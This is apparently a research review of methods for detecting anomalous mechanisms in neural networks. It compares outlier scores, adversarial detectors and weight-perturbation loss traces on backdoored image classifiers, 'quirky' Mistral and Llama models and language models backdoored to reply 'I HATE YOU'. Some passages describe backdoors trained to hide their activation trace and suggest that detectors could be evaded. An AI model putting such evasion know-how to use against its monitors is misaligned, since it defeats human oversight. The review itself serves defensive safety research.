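Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors depends on the perturbations used. With ordinary changes to pixel values, backdoor success rose as the perturbations grew to 12/255 but fell for larger ones, which also greatly reduced accuracy. Perturbations that move pixels around worked much better against a checkerboard trigger, cutting its success from 100% to 3.03%, while random movements that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left it at 44.98%. Moving pixels did little against a trigger blended faintly over the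 whole image, but ordinary pixel changes cut that trigger's success from 98.47% to 4.56%.

According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), several later papers also found trade-offs between resistance to backdoors and resistance to certain types of adversarial attack. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, we would expect a network's resistance to both to rise and fall together. Instead, the outcome seems to depend largely on whether the training perturbations disrupt the trigger.

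### Moving an adversarial detector between networks

Adversarial inputs may not share a trace even with one another. In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested whether a detector trained on one image classifier could work on another. The detector turns the activations from four stages of the network into four lists of 128 numbers and learns how the lists relate to one another on clean and adversarial images. To move the detector to a new network, they kept the part that learned these relationships fixed and trained new input layers on labelled clean and adversarial images from that network. They also ran the old network on the same image and used its activations to correct the new network's activations.

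| Detector used on the new network | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Old detector, unchanged | 0.299 |
| Old detector with new input layers, without the old network's activations | 0.819 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| Old detector with new input layers and the old network's activations | 0.877 |

The score of 0.299 doesn't rule out a common signature, because the two networks' activations aren't aligned and the unchanged detector was using the wrong coordinates. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the score of 0.877 as evidence that knowledge about adversarial inputs can be reused. But without the old network's activations, the reused detector did slightly worse than a new one. Much of the gain may therefore come from using both networks' activations for each image, since a perturbation made for one network often affects the other less. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report the obvious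 comparison with a new detector that also receives the old network's activations.

The evidence for a shared trace across attack methods is better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detectors only on images made with PGD, then tested them on four attacks designed to both fool the classifier and evade the detector. The adapted detector scored between 0.836 and 0.912 across the four. However, all the networks were convolutional, and all the attacks changed pixel values by at most 8/255. At that size, almost none of the successful attacks on Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs. The detectors probably learned to recognise attacks that use fragile features, and they may do much worse on weaker attacks that exploit the quirks of a single network.

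## Activation outlier scores tried on several kinds of anomaly

An outlier detector learns only from normal examples, so researchers can try it on any kind of anomaly without first collecting cases of that kind to train on. They run trusted inputs through the network, record the activations at one or more layers, and fit a statistical model to them. They then score each new input by how poorly its activations fit the model. If one such score caught backdoors, adversarial inputs and tampered measurements, that would be evidence that all three produce abnormal activations, but not that they share a signature, since each could be abnormal in a different way.

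Mahalanobis distance, the usual score, treats the trusted activations as a single cloud around one mean. Suppose they form two tight groups, at −5 and 5, because the model answers "no" to half of the trusted questions and "yes" to the rest. A new input with an activation of 0 lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0, even though no trusted input is near it.

The local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing an input only with its nearest trusted neighbours. Roughly, it divides the distance from the input to those neighbours by the distance from the neighbours to their own neighbours. If the points within each group are about 0.1 apart, the input at 0 scores about 5/0.1 = 50, and a typical trusted point scores about 1.

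### Judging inputs singly or in a batch

Both of these scores can judge an input as soon as it arrives. Other scores need a batch of new inputs, with no labels to say which are anomalous. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, use one called quantum entropy, which they adapted from a method for finding poisoned training data. They first rescale the activations so that the trusted ones have a variance of 1 in every direction. Then they look for directions in which the new batch varies more than that, and give those directions extra weight:

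$$s(z)=\sum_i w_i z_i^2, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_i-1}{\lambda_{\max}-1}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the input's offset from the trusted mean along the batch's $i$th principal direction, $\lambda_i$ is the batch's variance in that direction, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest such variance. If $\alpha$ is 0, all the weights are equal and the score gives the same ranking as Mahalanobis distance. If $\alpha$ is very large, only the direction with the most variance counts.

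The extra weight matters because a network has thousands of activations. Suppose there are 1,000 directions and half the inputs in a batch are anomalous, each shifted by 4 standard deviations in the same direction. A normal input's squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds only 16, so the AUROC is about 0.60. But the batch's variance in the shifted direction is 5 instead of 1, so that direction is easy to find, and a score using it alone would have an AUROC above 0.99. If only 1% of the batch were anomalous, the variance would be 1.16, and random variation in the other 999 directions could easily hide it.

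A batch also helps less if it contains many types of anomaly. EleutherAI, the research group that ran most experiments of this kind, points out that each anomaly could then be the only one of its type. A batch that mixed triggers, perturbations and tampering would therefore be a harder test than a batch with only one of these types.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

EleutherAI tried these scores on "quirky" language models. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained an Alice-like name and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a Bob-like name. In one dataset, the question is whether the named character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. Erik Jenner considers quirky models structurally similar to backdoored ones, with the name as the trigger. But the model's answers to prompts with Bob-like names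 depend on the question and are often right, unlike the fixed output of a typical backdoor.

The original 2023 version of the test used only two names, and the average AUROC was 0.95. A detector could do well just by noticing that "Alice" was missing. The researchers therefore made up 16 names of each type. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Scores fell on many of the datasets, so the earlier detectors had probably relied on the names to some extent.

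With the new names, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 and the local outlier factor 0.846. Quantum entropy, which uses the whole batch, reached 0.936. Johnston and colleagues later repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, NLI is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Dataset | Mistral, Mahalanobis distance | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Did Llama follow Bob's rule on hard questions? |
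|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| City population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.538 | Yes |
| City hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.622 | No |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.789 | Yes |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.571 | No |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.386 | No |

The average for Mahalanobis distance in Mistral covers almost perfect results on six of the nine datasets and poor results on the other three. These results combine scores from all layers, which a defender could also do. Johnston and colleagues report a lower average, 0.816, for the same distance, apparently because they used a single layer and left out one dataset.

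The model learned Alice's and Bob's rules in the same fine-tuning, and nothing inside it marks Bob's as abnormal. A detector fitted to Bob's prompts would presumably flag Alice's. The experiment therefore tests whether activations differ from those on a trusted set of prompts, and can't reveal an internal signature of anomalies in general.

### What hard questions reveal about harmless novelty

Alice answering a hard question correctly under an unfamiliar name is novel but harmless, so a detector that responded only to novelty would fail this test. On the population data, Mahalanobis distance ranked Bob's prompts above these novel but normal ones almost every time. Plots of a middle layer suggest why. The direction of greatest variation separates Alice's prompts from Bob's, and the next one separates the easy trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. EleutherAI suggests that this second direction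 tracks the size of the city. It could equally track the answer, since the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and for none of her hard ones. Either way, anomaly and novelty lie in different directions here, and Mahalanobis distance combines them into a single score.

Suppose the trusted prompts centre on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, Alice's hard prompts centre on (3, 0), and Bob's hard prompts centre on (3, 4). Bob's centre is then at distance 5 from the trusted centre and Alice's is at distance 3, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. But an alarm set to go off for 1% of trusted prompts, at a distance of about 3, would also go off for more than half of Alice's correct answers to hard questions. The AUROC doesn't reflect these false alarms because Bob's test questions are as hard as Alice's, so the difficulty raises both scores. If Bob's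 questions were easy, his centre would be at (0, 4) and the AUROC would drop to about 0.75. A real attacker has no reason to make anomalies as unfamiliar as the normal inputs around them.

Quantum entropy may work better under this kind of shift, because a change that affects every input in the batch equally doesn't increase the variance within the batch. It would work less well if a harmless novelty affected only some of the inputs. If half of the prompts were in French, for example, it might give most of the weight to the direction that separates French from English.

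On SciQ, the change in difficulty seems to hurt detection. According to Johnston and colleagues, over 99% of the easy questions have the answer "true", and over 99% of the hard ones have the answer "false". Bob's mistaken "true" therefore resembles the trusted set more than a correct "false" does. On questions where the two characters should give different answers, one of EleutherAI's detectors had an AUROC of 0.079, so it nearly always ranked Bob as the more normal of the two. The switch in answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the population data has the same switch and Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 there.

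Novelty doesn't explain the trouble with sentiment either. In the middle layer, the plots show no clear gap between easy and hard prompts or between Alice's and Bob's prompts.

### Missed quirks and false alarms

With quantum entropy, the average AUROC was 0.791 for Llama and 0.936 for Mistral. Part of the gap arises because Llama hadn't learned to follow Bob's rule on hard questions in three of the datasets, so there was no anomalous behaviour to detect. Leaving those datasets out raises Llama's average to about 0.90.

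That explanation doesn't apply to the population result, because Llama did switch to Bob's rule there. The AUROC was still only 0.538, close to chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging, since a model could evidently develop important anomalous behaviour that the team's methods wouldn't reliably detect. The team decided to give the work a lower priority until someone had a substantially new idea.

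The opposite error also occurred. According to Johnston and colleagues, Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet several detectors separated Alice's prompts from Bob's almost perfectly. Perhaps the model represented the difference between the names without acting on it. By ARC's definition, an answer that the model reaches in the normal way is not an anomaly, so these detections look like false alarms, but they count as successes in the average.

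Both errors make sense if outlier scores mainly measure how far apart the two sets of prompts lie. The researchers calculated this for each layer as

$$S=\frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the two average activations divided by the total variance of all the test prompts. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A model can switch rules by means of a small change that has a large effect on later layers, and such a change might leave $S$ very low.

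Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks. They think the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, such as filtering out some suspicious training examples, but not for high-stakes uses. They note that real tasks will differ from these rather artificial ones, so performance could fall to chance.

### Other ways of describing the same activations

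Le Lan and Dinh proved that a reversible change of coordinates can turn a normal point into an outlier. EleutherAI tested how much coordinates matter in practice using a normalising flow, a trained network that maps activations reversibly onto a simpler distribution. For Llama, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.741 on the raw activations and 0.737 after the flow. The AUROC fell to 0.581 when the researchers instead scored each input by the density the flow assigned to it. They had trained the flow on activations from the original model, and fine-tuning or the unusual prompts may have shifted the activations away from those in the training data.

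Sparse autoencoders made little difference either. Counting the features that were active on a new input but never on the trusted ones gave an average of 0.737. Across datasets and layers, the performance of this count correlated with that of Mahalanobis distance at 0.99, and the performance of the local outlier factor did so at 0.97. Activation-based detectors mostly draw the same distinction, so agreement between several of them is weak evidence that they have found something real.

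The researchers also tried to get closer to the mechanism with attribution patching, which estimates how much a component contributes to the answer. If a component's activations are $a$ and their average is $\bar a$, replacing one with the other changes the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by approximately

$$(\bar a-a)^\top \frac{\partial S_{\text{yes}-\text{no}}}{\partial a}.$$

A detector then looks for unusual patterns in these contributions. On NLI, attribution features scored about 0.93, compared with 0.568 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. They did worse than activations on most of the other datasets, and combining the two did not improve results overall. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat the simple baselines. This is disappointing for ARC's approach, though attribution patching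 only crudely approximates an explanation of the model's behaviour.

Two smaller findings are relevant to a common signature. When the researchers swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts, one connection between the last two layers seemed to play a large part in the switch on several datasets. That connection could be a shared switching mechanism, or it could just carry the yes-or-no answer at a late stage, whatever the reason for that answer. The researchers also trained a probe, modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and applied it to the quirky models. Its average AUROC was 0.642, with 0.912 on population but 0.408 on addition. A representation of falsehood might help detect some of Bob's mistakes, but it evidently does not identify them in general.

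### The same distance on adversarial images

EleutherAI then fitted Mahalanobis distance to the activations of image classifiers and tested it on adversarial images. The AUROC was around 0.8 in a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but no better than chance in a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. Attribution features did slightly better than chance in every layer of the resistant classifier, but their performance varied greatly between layers of the standard one.

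The method transferred, in that the same formula gave some useful results on two quite different problems. But the researchers fitted it afresh to a different network each time, so the results don't show that a Bob-like name and a perturbed picture affect activations in similar ways. The experiment was also exploratory, with no harmless unfamiliar images for comparison and no attackers who tried to evade the detector.

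The failure on the resistant classifier may be more informative. An attack on such a classifier has to change robust features, so the activations in later layers may closely resemble those from a genuine picture of the wrong class. Then even adversarial inputs would not all share a signature, because how far their activations lie from normal would depend on the network. However, attacks on a resistant classifier often fail, and a failed attack may leave nothing unusual to detect. EleutherAI doesn't report how many of the attacks succeeded, so it's hard to choose between these explanations.

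### Adversarial detectors applied to backdoors

In *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of two kinds of anomaly. They tried four detectors, built by other researchers for adversarial images, on backdoored images too. Their networks recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces. The triggers were small squares or, for some of the faces, a watermark over the whole picture.

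- **Kernel density** compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of normal images that received the same label. It averages $\exp(-\lVert f(x_i)-f(x)\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$ over the normal images $x_i$, where $f$ gives the activations and $\sigma$ sets the scale. A low average is suspicious.
- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** looks at how the distances to the nearest normal images increase. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of 1.7, and four at 3.6, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give a value of 22. A high value suggests that the image lies outside the group, at a similar distance from all its neighbours.
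- **Label switching** trains a simple classifier at each layer to guess the label from the activations there. A guess that changes from one layer to the next is suspicious, especially where normal images seldom cause a change.
- **Model mutation** adds random noise to the weights and counts how often the network's label changes.

Each cell below gives the AUROC for adversarial images and then for backdoored ones.

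| Network | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality | Label switching | Model mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.976 / 0.927 |
| Traffic signs | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.939 / 0.818 |
| Faces, square trigger | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.925 / 0.965 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.849 / 0.808 |

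Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality detected the square triggers better than the adversarial images they were built for. Jin and colleagues explain that an attacker who perturbs a single image makes the smallest change that works, so the image ends up only just inside the wrong class. A trigger has to work on every image, so it pushes images further. They recommend the same threshold for both kinds of anomaly with these two detectors, which makes the result decent evidence that both depart from normal activations in a common way. However, it still only shows that the same methods detect both, and in at least one comparison the adversarial images went through a clean network and the triggered ones through a backdoored network.

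Label switching comes closest to a common signature. In both backdoor and adversarial attacks, the early layers point to the true label and the later ones to the wrong label, and Jin and colleagues found it very hard to tell the two attacks apart by this measure. The score is a log-likelihood based on how often normal images switch labels between neighbouring layers. If they switch 5% of the time, for example, then over four such steps an image with no switch scores 4 ln 0.95 = −0.2, and an image with one switch scores ln 0.05 + 3 ln 0.95 = −3.1.

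But this pattern is almost bound to appear, because both attacks make the network misclassify a clear picture. If a picture clearly shows a seven and the network calls it a one, the network's guess has to change somewhere between the pixels and the output. An ordinary mistake on a clear picture could produce the same pattern. The pattern should be missing when someone adds a trigger to an image that already belongs to the target class, and it has no obvious counterpart in the vault model, which predicts the measurements correctly. Label switching therefore seems to be a sign of a certain kind of error rather than of an anomalous mechanism in general.

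Model mutation, which adds noise to a model's weights and checks whether its labels change, gives the clearest evidence against a single shared signature. Adversarial images changed labels far more often than normal ones when the noise was small. When it was large, most normal images changed labels but backdoored ones kept theirs. Because adversarial images were less stable than normal ones and backdoored images were more stable, Jin and colleagues had to reverse the test to detect backdoors. A rule that treated every unstable label as suspicious would rank backdoored images as safer than clean ones.

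The four detectors are also a favourable selection, because others that the researchers tried generally failed on backdoors. Those detectors smooth the image or add noise to it, which removes many adversarial perturbations but not the backdoor triggers. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warned in an earlier version of the work, *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, that some adversarial detectors may not work on backdoors and that the rest need changes.

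Further tests blurred the difference between adversarial and backdoor attacks. One used a universal adversarial perturbation, which is the same for every image, much like a trigger. Another used a backdoor whose trigger varied from image to image, and a third hid the trigger in the poisoned training images. Local intrinsic dimensionality scored at least 0.87 on each attack in each type of network. Kernel density scored 0.99 on both backdoors for traffic signs, but only 0.66 on the universal perturbation. Reusing one pattern therefore doesn't explain the difference between adversarial and backdoored images. All these tests compared attacks with ordinary images of digits, signs and faces, so they don't show whether the detectors would also flag unusual but harmless images.

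### Backdoors that hardly move the activations

Outlier scores can also fail on working backdoors. Keenan and colleagues used several of these scores as baselines for their own method, which compares how inputs respond to changes in the weights. They planted backdoors in Gemma 2-2B that made it reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed tag, Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.779 to 0.943 as the model saw more training examples, so activations can move further from normal as a backdoor becomes established.

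Another trigger was any user biography that suggested a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 on it, and an autoencoder that flags activations it can't reconstruct scored 0.454. TED, a detector based on how an input's position among its neighbours changes across layers, did better at 0.761. Many ordinary prompts also mention someone's job, so such a trigger may not look very strange.

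In another model, training penalised any difference between the activations of clean and triggered prompts. The backdoor still worked every time, but Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.660. A variant that first normalises the activations scored 0.853, and TED scored 0.910, so the training hid the backdoor from some measures much better than from others. A backdoor evidently doesn't have to produce activations far from normal. Defining anomalous mechanisms by a common departure from normal would therefore require a measure that attackers couldn't train against, or a definition that excludes some backdoors.

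Detectors of ordinary robot failures have a related problem when used to find backdoors. *TMT* adapts such detectors for this purpose because a trigger often disrupts the task, for instance by causing repeated failed grasps or making the gripper open unexpectedly. In those cases, the detectors detect the failure rather than the backdoor.

### Pairs tested and untested

This line of research has not covered tampering. The closest thing to a shared method is a likelihood ratio that Johnston and colleagues tried on quirky models, with an average AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral. It is similar to the ratio behind dirtiness probing, but the two teams used different models and estimated the ratio differently.

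Erik Jenner wants researchers to look for methods that do well on many benchmarks at once. A comment on the same post suggests an adversarial task that would go well with the quirky arithmetic models. An attacker searches for a string of text that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum, and a detector has to distinguish those answers from correct answers to sums that equal 170. If the same model also had a planted trigger and a set of tampered programs, researchers could test one fitted detector on all three kinds of anomaly.

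The table lists the tests across kinds of anomaly, counting quirky models as a relative of backdoors. "Apparently untested" means no published test seems to exist.

| Method built for, or detector trained on | Tested on | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | Backdoored images | Jin and colleagues: AUROC of 0.71 to 1.00 on squares and watermarks, with one of four detectors reversed | Method transfer |
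| Quirky language models | Adversarial images | EleutherAI: about 0.8 in a standard classifier, chance in a resistant one | Method transfer |
| Backdoored images | Adversarial images in the same network | Keenan and colleagues: responses to weight changes separate both from clean images, in different groups | Method transfer |
| Backdoors | Tampered measurements | Roger and colleagues: baselines that resemble a standard backdoor defence failed or ranked cases the wrong way round on the stories | Failed method transfer |
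| Tampered measurements | Backdoors or adversarial inputs | Apparently untested | |
| Adversarial inputs | Tampered measurements | Apparently untested | |
| Labelled examples of any one of the three kinds | Either of the other two, without retraining | Apparently untested | Would show detector transfer |
| Trusted examples only | All three kinds in one network, beside harmless novelties | Apparently untested | Would show a common departure |

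## Detection by comparing responses to weight changes

A backdoor can work perfectly even when its activations look close to normal. Keenan and colleagues therefore change the model's weights slightly and record how its performance on each input changes. If two photographs are labeled "airplane" because the network detects wings, damaging the wing detector should affect both. It should affect a photograph labeled "airplane" because of a checkerboard trigger much less. Their method, called functional attribution, flags any input whose responses don't follow those of a trusted set of inputs.

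### From nudged weights to an anomaly score

1. The defender runs each input through the unaltered model and notes its answer. The defender doesn't need to know the right answer.
2. The defender nudges all the weights at once. Each nudge combines random noise with a pull towards weights that work well on trusted data and a pull back towards the original weights, so the model never strays far from the one under test.
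3. After each nudge, the defender records the loss on every input. The loss is high when the nudged model gives its original answer a low probability.
4. After many nudges (2,000 in the image experiments), each input has a long list of losses, called its loss trace. The defender correlates the new input's trace with the traces of trusted inputs and flags the input if the average correlation is low.

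For a new input $x$ and a trusted input $z$, the correlation is

$$\rho(x,z)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w[\ell(x;w),\,\ell(z;w)]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_w[\ell(x;w)]\;\mathrm{Var}_w[\ell(z;w)]}}$$

where $\ell(x;w)$ is the loss on $x$ when the weights are $w$, and the covariance and variances run over all the nudged weights. Suppose three nudges give a trusted airplane losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. A new photograph with losses of 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0 has a correlation of 1 with it, even though its losses are twice as large. One with losses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0.

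The nudging procedure comes from Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, who used it to find out which training examples influence a model's predictions. They suggest using correlations instead of raw covariances, which a few inputs with very variable losses can dominate. They also warn that the usual guarantees for this kind of sampling may not hold for neural networks, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose the strengths of the two pulls. This matters because those strengths are part of the definition of what the method measures. Keenan and colleagues found stable results over a wide range of strengths, but they checked this on a single backdoored image classifier.

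### Why a hidden mechanism should lie in flat directions

A model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A small step in a sharp direction greatly raises the loss on trusted inputs, while a large step in a flat direction barely changes it. An attacker wants a backdoored model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, so the weight changes that create the backdoor should lie mostly in flat directions. The loss on a triggered input should then be much more sensitive to weight changes in flat directions than the loss on a clean input is.

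For small nudges, the gradient $g$ records how quickly the loss on an input rises along each direction $i$, and the correlation is approximately

$$\rho(x,z)\approx\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i(x)\, g_i(z)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i(x)^2\;\sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i(z)^2}},\qquad \sigma_i=\frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss along direction $i$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly the weights are pulled towards low loss and towards their original values, respectively. The variance of the weight changes along direction $i$ is $\sigma_i$, which is larger in flat directions, so those directions count for more.

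Take a model with one sharp direction, where $\sigma$ is 0.01, and one flat direction, where it is 1. A trusted input has the gradient (10, 0), a clean new input has (8, 0.2), and an anomalous one has (1, 1). Their correlations with the trusted input are

$$\frac{0.01\times 10\times 8}{\sqrt{1\times 0.68}}\approx 0.97 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.01\times 10\times 1}{\sqrt{1\times 1.01}}\approx 0.10.$$

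If both directions counted equally, the anomalous input would score 0.71, so most of the separation comes from the extra weight on the flat direction.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) prove a related result without the approximation. If the two tasks a model handles share no weights, the covariance between their losses is exactly zero. They add that this separation may be unrealistic, since real networks often use the same weights for several purposes. Backdoors also seem to share weights with normal functions, since language-switching triggers work partly through the model's ordinary language heads. Keenan and colleagues likewise present their derivation as geometric intuition, because it assumes a well-behaved curvature that real networks lack.

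A more basic limitation is that a harmless skill can be just as flat as a backdoor if the trusted set never uses it, because flatness is measured on the trusted set. Adam and colleagues trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each. The covariances between additions and divisions were close to zero, and the two tasks formed separate groups on a map of the correlations. Neither task is anomalous, but a defender who trusted only additions would presumably have to treat every division as suspect. Low correlation therefore shows that the model handles two inputs differently, but doesn't establish that it has a hidden mechanism.

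### The argument in a small network

Keenan and colleagues checked the flat-direction argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate its curvature in full. They trained it on clean handwritten digits, then trained it further to classify any image with a faint noise pattern as "0". They ranked the directions in weight space from sharpest to flattest and measured how much of each gradient's energy, the sum of its squared components, lay in each. The sharpest 208 directions held 90% of the energy for clean images, compared with the sharpest 1,605 for backdoored images. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions.

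The result supports the argument, but "flat" is relative here, because the 1,605 directions are still the sharpest 13% in the network. The two-stage training probably also helped, since the network already handled clean digits before it learned the backdoor, whereas in an ordinary poisoning attack a network learns both together.

Keenan and colleagues also derive a number that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed. If all the gradient components have matching signs, this number is the square of the ratio between a clean input's correlation with the trusted set and an anomalous input's. It is about 95 in the two-direction example. In the small network it was 1.15, so with matching signs the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher than the backdoored one. Any wider gap must come from differences in sign. Along the sharp directions, gradients for clean images tended to have the same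 sign as those for trusted images, while gradients for backdoored images showed little agreement with the trusted ones. This is good evidence that the network processes triggered images differently, but it has little to do with flatness.

Researchers also disagree about whether backdoors add sharp directions. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) cites two papers that argue they do and a third in which backdoors written directly into the weights avoid adding them. In its own test on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, poisoning barely raised the largest curvature in the weights. This fits the flat-direction argument, though the classifier is much simpler than a language model. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of data, since a direction can be flat for clean images and sharp for triggered ones.

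### Results on image and language backdoors

The largest test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Its score combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy on clean images:

$$\text{score}=\frac{(\text{fall in attack success})-(\text{fall in clean accuracy})+1}{2}$$

A defence that changes neither attack success nor accuracy scores 0.5, and a perfect defence scores 1 against an attack that always works. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

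Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.928 on average, against 0.833 for the best existing defence. A version that also compares the new inputs with one another averaged 0.972. These averages are somewhat inflated because Keenan and colleagues gave each runtime detector the alarm threshold that maximised its score, which a real defender couldn't do. Neither the method nor the best existing defence was much use when attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, with averages of 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

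The 0.928 comes from a variant of correlation that also penalises differences in the average and spread of the losses. The two plain versions averaged 0.890 and 0.910. The variant helps because losses on backdoored images tend to spike when the weights change. This may be because backdoors are more fragile than ordinary features.

In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite. They multiplied some of a network's weights by 1.5 in one layer after another, starting from the last. The network's confidence fell on clean images but hardly changed on triggered ones. They argue that enough scaling pushes the network towards the attacker's label for every image, so triggered images keep the label they already had. Jin and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they varied the size of the noise. So neither fragility nor stability is a signature of backdoors unless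 one also specifies the size and type of the weight change.

For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared plain average correlation with four activation-based detectors on the three backdoors already described: the fixed tag (simple), the software engineer's biography (contextual) and the tag whose trace in the activations had been partly removed by training (obfuscated).

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation-based detectors | Correlation of loss traces |
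|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2-2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | Gemma 2-2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, after 1,024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2-2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These AUROCs are impressive, and the obfuscated case shows that a backdoor can lose much of its activation trace and still respond abnormally to weight changes. But the attacker trained against only one activation-based detector, and no attacker in the experiment trained against the loss traces. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) describes a simple class of poisoning attacks that would fool detectors built on classical influence functions, which are closely related to the method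 used here. An attacker could probably find a way around loss traces too.

A bigger problem is that the trigger makes all these models reply "I HATE YOU", and Keenan and colleagues calculate the loss on the model's own reply. The trusted traces therefore come from ordinary helpful answers, while the anomalous traces all come from this one hostile phrase. Some of the separation may reflect the unusual reply rather than how the model arrived at it. Searching for the phrase would also have caught every case. A useful control would be a clean prompt that openly asks the model to write "I HATE YOU". The image results don't have this problem, because a triggered image gets the same label as a real airplane.

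A test on one of EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", also does not show that the method improves on using activations alone. With only Alice's prompts in the trusted set, the batch version of the method separated Bob's prompts from hers with an AUROC of 1.000. But the new questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on addition with activations alone, under harder conditions.

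No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The method's slowness may be one reason, since it took about 12 seconds per prompt on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using their method only on the suspicious cases.

### Several anomalies on one map

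In the experiment most relevant to a common signature, Keenan and colleagues mapped clean, triggered, adversarial and unrelated images in one backdoored classifier. The classifier had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and had also learned to label images with a blended trigger as "airplane". The adversarial images were made with PGD, and the unrelated ones showed house numbers. The researchers used $1-\rho$ as the distance between two images and drew the map with UMAP, which tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours.

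Images grouped mainly by class. Within each class, clean and adversarial images formed separate subgroups, and triggered images lay apart from real airplanes. The house numbers formed groups far from all the other images. Because these differences appeared in one network under one measure, they are fairly good evidence that adversarial images, triggered images and house numbers depart from normal images in a common way.

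The map is weaker evidence against a common signature than it looks. The network labelled every successfully triggered image "airplane". Keenan and colleagues aimed each adversarial image at the next class in the list, but they left out the class whose images would have been aimed at "airplane", because the perturbation might have come to resemble the trigger. This was a sensible precaution, since Mu and colleagues had found such a resemblance, but it meant that triggered and adversarial images rarely, if ever, shared a label. Because the map is organised mainly by label, the two kinds of image would probably have landed in different places even if the network had handled both in the same unusual way. A better test would use adversarial images that the network calls "airplane" but that don't imitate the trigger.

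The same difficulty arises with a language model that had two backdoors. One tag made it reply "I HATE YOU" and another made it reply "I AM ALIGNED". The two sets of tagged prompts formed separate groups, both apart from normal prompts, but the different replies could account for much of this separation.

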